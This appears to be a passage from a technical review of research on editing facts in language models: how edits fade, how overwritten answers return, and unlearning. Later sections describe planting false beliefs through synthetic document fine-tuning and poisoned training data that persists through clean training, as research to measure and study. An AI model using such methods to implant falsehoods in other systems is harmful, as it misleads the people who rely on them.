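When researchers edit a fact into a pretrained model and then fine-tune the model on something else, the edited fact usually fades faster than the facts from pretraining. This doesn't show that late learning is the cause, because the edited facts were also mostly false, they relied on one wording, and researchers inserted them with an unusual method. How long they lasted also depended heavily on the editing method.

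### Edited and original facts in the same model

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the most direct comparison. They chose facts that GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B could already recall, replaced 50 of them with false versions (such as "Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5") and left another 100 unchanged. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material and tested both groups of facts again. They removed training texts that shared key words with any test fact, so that the fine-tuning would neither contradict nor refresh it.

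They made the edits with ROME, with MEMIT, by ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and with MALMEN, which trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. MEMIT edited ten facts at a time and the other methods one. These are the shares of facts that Llama 3 still got right after instruction tuning:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Original facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
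| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Wen and Zhang tried four kinds of later training on GPT-2 XL: web text, film-review classification, instruction tuning, and 3,000 other facts in the same format as the edits. The model kept about 80% of its original facts in every case. After each of the first three, facts edited with ROME and MEMIT lasted least well, while those edited with MALMEN lasted about as well as the originals. After training on other facts, however, ROME's edits lasted best, and MALMEN's did worse than the original facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of the prompt, so later text in another format disturbs it more.

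The 80% is hard to interpret because the original facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% right after editing, and fine-tuning then lowered that very little. Fine-tuning an unedited model also left about 80%. Oddly, a single ROME edit breaks about a fifth of the unrelated facts, but a whole round of fine-tuning afterwards breaks hardly any more. Perhaps the same weakly held facts fail after any change to the weights. During fine-tuning, MALMEN's edited facts lost about 18 points and the original facts lost very little, so their nearly equal percentages don't mean they faded equally.

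The edited facts faded even though they started out strong. Their answers had an average probability above 99% after ROME, against about 60% for the original facts. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL gave Microsoft a probability of 0.258 and Nokia 0.201 for Windows Mobile, a log-odds margin of about 0.25. After the edit, Apple had 0.992 and Nokia 0.004, a margin of 5.5. Less than half a pass through the web text cut Apple's margin over its nearest rival, by then Intel, to 0.5, and after 0.8 of a pass Intel was ahead. A wide margin on one prompt evidently gives little protection against later training.

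The edited facts in the Llama 3 table were all false and all added equally late, yet the share that survived ranged from 37% to 82% depending on the method. Lateness may still contribute to the gap between edited and original facts, but the choice of method alone can make a difference about as large as the largest such gap.

### How much the decay varies

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured the decay of edits in 254 configurations. They edited four main models with MEMIT, MEND (which, like MALMEN, uses a second network) and AlphaEdit, a method that confines changes to directions the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. They then fine-tuned the models fully, with LoRA, or with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions:

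| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

On average, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the original success rate, and LoRA and DoRA each removed just under 30%. But full fine-tuning removed 4.5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2, so edited facts don't fade at a typical rate.

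Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts about real entities, usually erased more edits than fine-tuning on commonsense questions. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, 76% survived fine-tuning on HotpotQA, compared with 90% for commonsense questions.

AlphaEdit's edits were often the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that don't affect its loss. This is hard to reconcile with the linear model of early exposure, in which knowledge survives because later training leaves unused directions alone. But real fine-tuning data probably do activate some of those directions.

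Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, fine-tuning undid 25.27% of the successful ones. But the overall success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, so if both figures used the same scoring, at least 44% of the successful edits must have been undone.

A similar problem affects Cheng and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them. After 100 and 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, edit success was 66% and 58% when they tuned only the edited layers, and 72% and 60% when they tuned only the others. They compare these results with 98% and 90.55% for tuning all layers, but those figures match the ones they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. For Llama 2 with DoRA, they report 61% and 57%. If the comparison used the wrong model's figures, tuning fewer layers did not remove more edits than tuning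 all of them.

Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as original ones when they fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth of GPT-2 XL's 48, which left the edited layer unchanged. The edited facts were still added after the original ones, so this is further evidence that fast fading depends on how the edit was made.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether edited models still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that nobody had edited, but they did not measure how well pretrained facts lasted. Fine-tuning the edited layers after 100 AlphaEdit edits raised the score on this check from 77% to 84%, while the success of the edits fell from 96% to 66%. Original knowledge seems to have held up better than the edits, but the unedited model had scored only 69%, so the score reflects more than retention.

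### Deliberate unlearning

Unlearning experiments are less direct evidence, because they target particular facts and ordinary later training doesn't. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the released pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had extra LoRA fine-tuning on DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 facts the model already knew. They ranked the facts' popularity by how many Wikipedia language editions and sister sites link to their subject and answer, then tried to remove the most popular 5% or the least popular 5% of facts about cities.

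They used three unlearning methods, and another language model judged the accuracy of the answers:

| Facts to remove | Model | Accuracy on those facts | Accuracy on other city facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | Pretrained | 58% → 35–37% | 84% → 67–75% |
| Rare | With extra fine-tuning | 77% → 51–57% | 86% → 83–85% |
| Popular | Pretrained | 92% → 79–82% | 84% → 75–82% |
| Popular | With extra fine-tuning | 86% → 25–28% | 86% → 56–68% |

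The two models differed most on popular facts, where the pretrained model lost 10 to 12 points and the model with extra fine-tuning lost about 60. Borisiuk and colleagues also argue that the pretrained model relearned these facts, because its answers came to share more words with the reference answers. But those answers were less accurate than before by their judge's scores, so the wording probably moved closer to the reference while the content got worse.

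The experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning keeps facts in a separate, weaker store, since both versions had learned every fact in pretraining. If fine-tuning had added a separate store on top, removing it should have left the pretrained knowledge in place, and accuracy should have stopped near the 80% that the pretrained model kept. Instead it fell to about 26%. Some of the loss was general damage, because the same model also became much worse at other city facts. The extra training may also have tied the facts to the exact question format that the unlearning then targeted.

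The result also depends on whether the extra fine-tuning updated all the weights or used LoRA. With all the weights trained, one unlearning method left the word-overlap score for popular facts at 0.997, almost exactly where it had started. With LoRA, the same method reduced the score to 0.364. One possible reason is a difference in how probable the correct answers were before unlearning. Gradient ascent, the simplest of the three methods, reverses ordinary training, so each step lowers the correct answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. That factor is 0.2 at p = 0.8 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the logit of a nearly certain answer hardly changes at first. A fact from any stage of training can therefore be hard to unlearn if recent training raised its probability close to 1.

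The contrast also does not hold for Gemma 7B, although Borisiuk and colleagues write that this model shows the same qualitative pattern. After extra fine-tuning, two of the three methods lowered its accuracy on popular facts by only 2 points, compared with 4 and 35 points without the extra fine-tuning.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares different facts from the two stages in models that handle images as well as text. It pairs real faces and landmarks with invented ones that the models learned in fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. According to the paper, invented facts may be easier to remove because they tend to be isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge.

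Access to the training text may also matter. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found that unlearning removed knowledge of invented authors more completely than real knowledge, and attributes this to having the full fine-tuning data available during unlearning. Nobody has an equivalent list of every text that taught a model about a real person. The survey *SoK* (2025) also notes that fine-tuned models are prone to ordinary forgetting, which can look like successful removal in an unlearning test.

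### Pretrained facts can collapse too

In other experiments, the pretrained facts faded quickly. *How do language models learn facts?* reports on a small model that learned the details of 64,000 invented people over 16,000 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its predictions about the original people had become far worse, although it had learned very little about the new ones. It did learn the new details with longer training. Fine-tuning on a larger number of new people made the damage worse.

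Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data (replay) reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover what it had lost, but it did not prevent the initial collapse. Without replay, some answers about the original people stayed correct even when the average prediction was hardly better than a guess from overall frequencies.

Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data did no comparable harm. In one test, the model answered accurately about a small, frequently mentioned group and got about half the questions right on everyone else. Fine-tuning on the less frequently mentioned people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%, and accuracy elsewhere did not collapse rapidly. The damage therefore came from introducing new people. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same when they removed unknown facts from their fine-tuning data.

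Gekhman and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, that a model fine-tuned on a mixture of known and unknown facts learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Slow learning lengthens the period in which fine-tuning can damage older facts before the model has learned the new ones.

These results seem to contradict Wen and Zhang's, in which GPT-2 XL kept about 80% of its original facts even after training on 3,000 facts it had previously got wrong. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The biography model had only 44 million weights outside its word embeddings, and everything it knew had the same form as the new material. GPT-2 XL is far larger, and Wen and Zhang included only facts it answered with a clear lead and removed training texts with overlapping key words. Both results fit the view that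 pretrained facts are vulnerable to later training that closely resembles them but safe from training that has little in common with them.

Late-learned facts do not always fade quickly. In the OLMo 2 rerun, documents seen during mid-training kept most of their average effect through post-training. In the biomedical study by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, continued exposure also protected codes the model already knew, so part of the apparent effect of training stage may come from whether later training mentions a fact again.

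### What a matched experiment would need

"Training stage" combines how much training the model has had when it learns a fact with the procedure used to teach it. That procedure is either scattered exposures in general text or a short burst on narrow data. An experiment could separate the two factors by teaching invented facts to an early and a late checkpoint of the same model, using both procedures at each. The facts should contradict nothing the model knows and be assigned at random to each combination of checkpoint and procedure.

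Every fact would need the same number of exposures in the same variety of wordings, with equal learning rates and batch sizes. Each copy of the model would then go straight into the same later training, so that no fact had extra time to fade first. Because equal exposure can still produce unequal strength, the researchers should compare facts that start from similar margins on wordings they did not train. The effect of learning late would be:

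(late margin before − late margin after) − (early margin before − early margin after)

A positive result means the late facts faded more. The experiment would also need far more than the 50 edited facts that Wen and Zhang used. If 80% of early facts and 75% of late ones survived, a standard comparison would need about 1,100 facts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Early-learned and late-learned facts are hard to compare under fully matched conditions. The same later text will probably change a less-trained model more than a more-trained one, because the less-trained model predicts it less well. Another option is to teach both groups of facts to one model and keep repeating the early facts until the late ones are equally strong. Both groups then undergo the same later weight changes, but the early facts will have had more exposures.

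None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions. Chang and colleagues' constant-rate test of three OLMo checkpoints came close to meeting the one on maturity, but it used only one procedure and measured log-probability rather than answers.

Another experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* kept the form of the facts the same, splitting 64,000 invented people into groups and training a model on one group at a time. Later in training, the model learned new groups more easily but forgot old ones more severely. Near the end, when the learning rate was very small, the model barely learned the last group and forgot so slowly that it could remember the second-to-last group better. The learning rate fell throughout the main version of this experiment, and earlier groups had more time to fade, so it can't isolate the effect of when a fact was learned either.

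A test that doesn't change pretraining would take less compute. Researchers could teach a model the same new facts, half true and half false, with ROME and with varied documents, then repeat Wen and Zhang's later training. The model would learn all the facts equally late, so any differences in fading would show how much falsehood and the editing method each contribute.

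## Why do original answers come back after a fact has been overwritten?

Original answers can come back because replacing a fact often leaves the old answer recoverable from the model's weights. The evidence is good for the editing methods ROME and MEMIT but more mixed for ordinary fine-tuning, where in one experiment the planted answers became more common during later clean training. It is unclear how often an old answer returns when the prompt doesn't mention it.

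### One edit and its reversal

Suppose Llama 3 8B Instruct is edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The edited model gives the new answer to that prompt, but if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to answering Joe Biden. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing.

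An edit can fade during later training without the original answer coming back. When Wen and Zhang's Apple edit faded, the model gave another false answer, Intel, instead of returning to the original, Microsoft.

Xie and colleagues put one of three prefixes before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question like the one about Joe Biden. The table shows how often the model then gave the old answer to prompts from CounterFact, in that order:

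| Editing method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 35 / 34 / 34% | 42 / 43 / 41% | not reported |
| ROME | 55 / 62 / 38% | 56 / 53 / 64% | 60 / 49 / 68% |
| MEMIT | 53 / 40 / 37% | 35 / 31 / 37% | 74 / 79 / 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 73 / 68 / 35% | 54 / 48 / 41% | 73 / 68 / 55% |

Without a prefix, the new answer was more probable than the old one in at least 98% of cases for every method in the table. With prefixes, no method consistently kept the old answer from coming back. MEMIT's edits reverted least often on the smaller Qwen model but were among the most likely to revert on the larger one.

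These percentages overstate how often edits revert in general. The researchers used ROME, MEMIT or MEND to edit facts the model knew, then kept only the facts for which a prefix had already brought back the old answer under at least one of those methods.

### How attention brings the old answer back

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token of the prompt, and every layer adds to it through an attention module and an MLP module. Attention modules carry information between token positions. MLP modules, which include the matrices that ROME and MEMIT edit, transform the vector at a single position. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, so some layer has to add the answer to that vector.

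Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with a prefix. They then repeated the plain run, replacing the vector at one position and layer with its counterpart from the prefixed run. Swapping the vector at the last token of the subject ("States") had most of its effect in early layers, where it made the new answer less probable. Swapping it at the final position had most of its effect in late layers, where it pushed the old answer ahead of the new one.

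The logit lens helps locate the modules responsible by applying the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the model had to answer at that point. In this analysis, MLP modules tended to lower the old answer's probability at the final position, while certain late attention modules raised it sharply. At the subject's last token, the prefix slowed the build-up of the new answer, but the new answer still ranked above the old one in the early layers. It therefore seems that the prefix weakens the new answer early on and late attention modules then supply the old one.

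When the researchers set the output of the critical attention modules to zero, the swap no longer put the old answer ahead. They also tested individual heads, which work in parallel inside an attention module. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, switching off the heads that most favoured the old answer lowered its probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer lost 16 to 25 percentage points but still led on average in every combination, so these heads explain only part of the reversion.

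#### The singular-value test

Each head multiplies an internal vector x by an output matrix W to produce what it adds to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits that output into separate directions:

Wx = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …, where λᵢ = σᵢ(vᵢ · x)

The left singular vectors uᵢ are fixed directions in which the head can write. The vectors vᵢ and strengths σᵢ are also fixed, so only the coefficients λᵢ depend on the prompt. Xie and colleagues set each coefficient to zero in turn and measured how much the old answer's probability fell under the logit lens. They then kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect.

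In one attention head in Llama 3's last layer, the top 10% of directions together put the old answer among the five most likely tokens in 73% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the new answer. In a weaker head, the figures were 10% and 0%. The researchers had picked the directions for their effect on the old answer, which partly explains the contrast.

Their intervention, which removed the chosen directions while the model processed the prefixed prompt, is more informative. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, removing the top 10% lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 23%. Across all six combinations of model and method, the old answer's probability fell by 8 to 13 percentage points and the new answer's rose by 5 to 8. The directions therefore help cause the reversion, but their effect is modest.

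#### Retrieval or copying?

This evidence doesn't show where the heads get the old answer. Every prefix names or describes it, so a head could be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt rather than retrieving it from the weights. *LMEnt* showed that a single false statement in a prompt can override what a model has learned. Ma and colleagues' edited models rarely gave the old answer on ordinary rewordings, which didn't add it as a hint.

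A simple control would be to name somebody else in the question. If the model answered "Barack Obama" to "Is Barack Obama the President of the U.S.?" about as often as it reverts to the original answer, the reversion would provide little evidence about stored knowledge.

A smaller experiment partly addresses this objection. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to stop giving certain facts, then used an automated search to find prompts that made the model give them again. These prompts don't have to contain the answer. In 50 cases, removing the top 10% of directions lowered the original answer's probability from 54% to 29%, so similar directions seem to matter even when the prompt may not supply the answer.

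### Suppression or erasure?

An edit erases a fact if nothing in the weights still favours the old answer, and suppresses it if the old answer is recoverable but overridden by a stronger signal. In one sense, ROME and LoRA edits are always reversible, because both methods add a matrix to the original weights, and anyone who knows that matrix can subtract it. The more interesting test is whether the old answer can return without information about the particular edit.

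Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied edits such as changing the completion of "Marie Curie discovered" from radium to krypton. They trained a mask of ones and zeros that applies to the edited weight matrix. A one keeps the edited weight, and a zero sets it to zero without restoring its original value. They trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights and keep the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

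For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained the mask on one edited layer and tested it on another 1,000 edits. These are the results on the unseen edits:

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Edits reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
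| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

Holmov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that removing a small share of the edited weights, typically under 10%, reversed over 70% of unseen edits. This fairly describes most of their results, but not those for ROME on Qwen2.5. "Reversed" means only that the old answer became more probable than the new one. The model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

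The mask had no information about the old answers in the test edits. It might have learned to favour common answers, since the 1,700 ROME test facts had only 204 different true answers, but this probably explains little of the result. The mask also reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2 for types of fact absent from its training. In most cases, the edited models evidently still contained enough information to recover the old answer.

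#### How the new answer wins

At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, ROME's signal for the new answer was about 35 times as strong as the unedited model's signal for the original one. Later attention modules added far more support for the new answer than they had for the original before the edit, while later MLP modules changed little. The mask removed most of this extra support from attention, and the original answer returned. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without overwriting them.

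Late attention therefore helps the new answer in their study and the old one in Xie and colleagues' study. These findings are compatible because attention carries forward whatever the prompt and the earlier layers make prominent. On the plain prompt, it carries forward the edit's unusually strong signal. After a prefix, the signal for the new answer is weaker and the prompt contains a cue for the old one.

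The mask seems to block a route that many edits rely on, rather than simply undoing the largest weight changes. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had changed the masked weights only about a tenth as much as the edited weights on average. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They describe the route as necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. A random mask of the same size would help show how much of the drop comes from blocking that route.

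Other layers might hold enough information to produce the old answer without the edited matrix, even if ROME is right that a middle layer works as a lookup table. The experiment is strong evidence that the model keeps the fact somewhere, but weaker evidence about where. It didn't test MEND or AlphaEdit, so its conclusion may not apply to them.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on false facts

Xie and colleagues also used fine-tuning to make the same replacements. On CounterFact, the three prefixes brought back the old answer 29% to 49% of the time in Llama 3, 43% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model and 40% to 58% in the larger one. On zsRE, the rates reached 89% for Llama 3, but fine-tuning had made the new answer more probable in only about 74% of those cases to begin with. They tested the attention explanation only on edits by ROME and MEMIT, so it may not explain reversion after fine-tuning.

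*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that old facts can survive ordinary training on false ones. The researchers took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and changed some of them, for example by moving Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing the false versions, with each false fact appearing about 60 times. The researchers trained a model on these passages with LoRA, then tried to reduce the passages' influence using unlearning methods that had no access to the correct facts.

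Gradient ascent removed the false answers but did poorly at restoring the true ones. Negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted text as a response the model should disfavour, restored the original knowledge in most cases. The unlearning data didn't contain the correct answers, so they must have come from the model. Restoration worked better for facts the model was originally confident about, which fits the idea that entrenched facts are harder to overwrite.

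In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that pretrained facts remained largely recoverable after unlearning, even when the unlearning method was training on incorrect answers. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove.

The old answer doesn't necessarily return on its own. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was trained on false statements about capital cities, then for 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries. The model began 121 of 165 answers with the planted city before this clean training and 146 afterwards. In earlier tests with Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma models, planted answers also survived clean training, but the same amount of training on the true statements suppressed them.

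The clean-training result is consistent with Rezaei and colleagues' findings, because unlearning trains the model directly against the false passages, while the clean training only left the false statements out. A model can therefore retain enough of the original fact for a targeted method to recover it, yet keep giving the false answer in ordinary use. The clean-training result does make it less likely that fine-tuned falsehoods generally wear off and the original answers return.

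### Does fine-tuning change which behaviour a prompt calls up?

One hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to a type of prompt, while leaving older knowledge in place. Palit and colleagues cite earlier research in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model appeared to have lost.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies. They describe performance as a combination of knowledge and task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that fine-tuning, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

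The researchers then trained copies of the model for one pass on questions about half the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% at step 150 and still reached 96% at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

Palit and colleagues explain how training could hide many facts at once. Prompts about different people share much of their structure ("The hometown of … is"), so training on new facts also moves the internal vectors of old ones. In their simplified model, the rate of movement for every old fact is approximately:

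−α × (average gradient on the new facts)

Here α is the share of structure that the prompts have in common. If all the new answers come from one group of cities, this shift favours that group for every person, so its cities outrank old answers from outside the group. But the old facts mostly keep their positions relative to one another, so subtracting the shift brings them back.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and then removed the strongest singular direction from each weight update. This restored most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model recalled fewer new facts, but it did better on old facts than the unedited fine-tuned model had at the same accuracy on new ones.

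Without this intervention, the model recovered the old facts during training only if the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. The old facts stayed hidden when the model learned which companies made real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict the type of company that makes it, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it.

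In both studies, the new facts are about different subjects from the original ones, so neither study tests direct replacement. Training a model to contradict a fact also changes its response to that particular subject, and according to Palit and colleagues, lasting loss comes from changes specific to individual facts. Removing a shared direction may therefore be less effective at recovering a fact that training has directly contradicted.

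### Three explanations

The old answer could return because the model stores it in several places, because the new answer depends on narrow cues, or because the update only suppresses the old answer. A simple extension of the margin argument shows how these can work together. Let M be the old answer's lead over the new one in the parts of the model that the update leaves unchanged. Let E be the boost that the update gives the new answer on the trained prompt, k the share of that boost that carries over to another prompt, and c any extra support that the other prompt gives the old answer. The old answer beats the new one if:

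M + c > kE

Suppose the old answer's score, M, is 5 and the new answer's score on the trained prompt, E, is 8, so the new answer leads by 3. In another context, E might be multiplied by a k of 0.75, which lowers the new answer's score to 6 and its lead to 1. If the prompt also names the old answer, and this adds a c of 2 to the old answer's score, the old answer leads by 7 to 6. If the update had erased the old fact, M would be zero and the new answer would still lead by 6 to 2.

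| Explanation | What should bring the old answer back | What should prevent its return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant storage (other copies keep M high) | Prompts that reach a copy the update missed | Changing the fact in more places |
| Narrow cues (k is low away from the trained wording) | Unfamiliar wording or context, even without naming the old answer | Teaching the new answer in varied wording and contexts |
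| Suppression (E outweighs M but doesn't reduce it) | Removing the new signal, even on the trained prompt | Training that reduces M itself |

Holmov and colleagues' mask gives the clearest support for suppression. It brought old answers back on the edited prompts themselves, so a change of wording can't explain their return. But redundant storage could also explain this result, since copies of the fact elsewhere in the model could supply the old answer once the new signal is gone.

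The evidence for redundancy as a separate cause is weaker. In Xie and colleagues' tests, MEMIT's edits didn't consistently revert less often than ROME's, even though MEMIT changes several layers and ROME only one. But the layers MEMIT changes are adjacent, so copies of the original fact in more distant layers could survive both methods. A better test would change the same fact in widely separated layers while keeping the strength of the new answer constant.

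Narrow cues matter too, because the prefixes weakened the new answer in early layers. *NAMET* (2025) reports an editing method whose accuracy stays high after prefixes of up to 200 tokens, so this weakness may be partly fixable. A prefix that contains the old answer could be a harder test than a long prefix. But narrow cues alone don't explain why the old answer returns instead of some third answer.

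To test whether a fine-tuned model copies old answers from the prompt or recalls them from its weights, researchers could teach the same replacements through one repeated sentence or through varied documents. They could then question each model with no prefix, with a prefix that names the old answer, and with one that names an unrelated answer. They could also include invented facts, whose supposed old answers never appeared in the training data. If models gave these invented answers as often as real old answers when the prefix named them, copying from the prompt would explain the apparent resurfacing. If real old answers appeared much more often, especially without being named, they would have to come from the weights.

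## Do fine-tuned facts stand up to challenge as well as pretrained ones?

How well a fine-tuned fact stands up to challenge depends mainly on how well it fits with what the model learned in pretraining. After training on thousands of varied documents, models mostly kept repeating plausible false claims when researchers questioned them or argued back. They gave up claims that contradict basic knowledge more easily. Researchers have hardly tested true new facts this way. Only one experiment put similar pressure on pretrained facts. For most kinds of claim, it found that models gave up the fine-tuned and pretrained versions to about the same extent.

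### Training on an invented world

Wang and colleagues described synthetic document fine-tuning in April 2025 on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, and Slocum and colleagues based their procedure on it. All the documents for a claim draw on one written account of a world in which the claim is true. This account can be quite detailed. For the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, it names the supposed discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and describes a hedge fund that profits from the pattern. The detail helps because a false claim leaves questions open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

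The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, per claim. Models usually adopted the false answer after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, although more documents continued to help with the least plausible claims. Repeating a smaller set also worked for the more plausible claims. But for one implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, lowered agreement on open questions from 80% to 50%.

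Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
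| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They compared synthetic document fine-tuning with the knowledge editing method AlphaEdit and with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). They chose the most effective of 20 candidate system prompts.

Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Leaving these out can make a claim look more firmly held than it is. If 40 of 100 answers fit the false version, 20 fit the true one and 40 are ambiguous, the reported rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, although only 40% of all answers fit the false version.

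### Using a claim without a reminder

The researchers use "belief depth" to mean the extent to which a planted claim behaves like genuine knowledge. They measured it by generality, robustness and how closely the claim's internal representations resemble those of genuine knowledge.

Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, after planting the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuned and prompted models both used planted claims widely in such tests, but did worse with egregious ones in practical tasks. The fine-tuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

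AlphaEdit largely failed these tests. It links a short subject to a short answer, so the researchers had to break each account into many separate edits, and the edited model often didn't connect them. This is good evidence that AlphaEdit handles complex accounts badly, but weaker evidence about how it handles simple replacements, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from a larger number of different prompts made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples help a model use a fact. Both findings concern use immediately after training.

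### Scrutiny and argument

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage containing the fine-tuned claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

The warning lowered the fine-tuned models' agreement with the claims only slightly, while prompted models dropped the claims much more often. Fine-tuned models looking for errors usually missed the planted falsehood unless it was egregious. They also stuck to most of the claims in the debates. Claims inserted with AlphaEdit held up poorly under pressure.

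A single score for how firmly a model holds a claim can be misleading, because a model can pass one test and fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law, for example, used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates Wang and colleagues' work, argues that measurement is the core problem in this field because models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked.

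Pretending doesn't seem to explain the fine-tuned models' answers. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend the claims were true, it did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model switched between the true and false answers in 10% of cases or fewer. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. But rare switching in both directions doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds planted facts especially firmly.

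The debates may also have been easier to withstand than they sound. One false claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. In the published debate with the fine-tuned model, the opponent argued that such a close vote could hardly have had immediate legal effects, but never said that the amendment had failed. A 52% vote is enough to pass an amendment, so this argument shouldn't have changed the model's answer, whether or not the claim was true.

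### The same evidence against a pretrained fact

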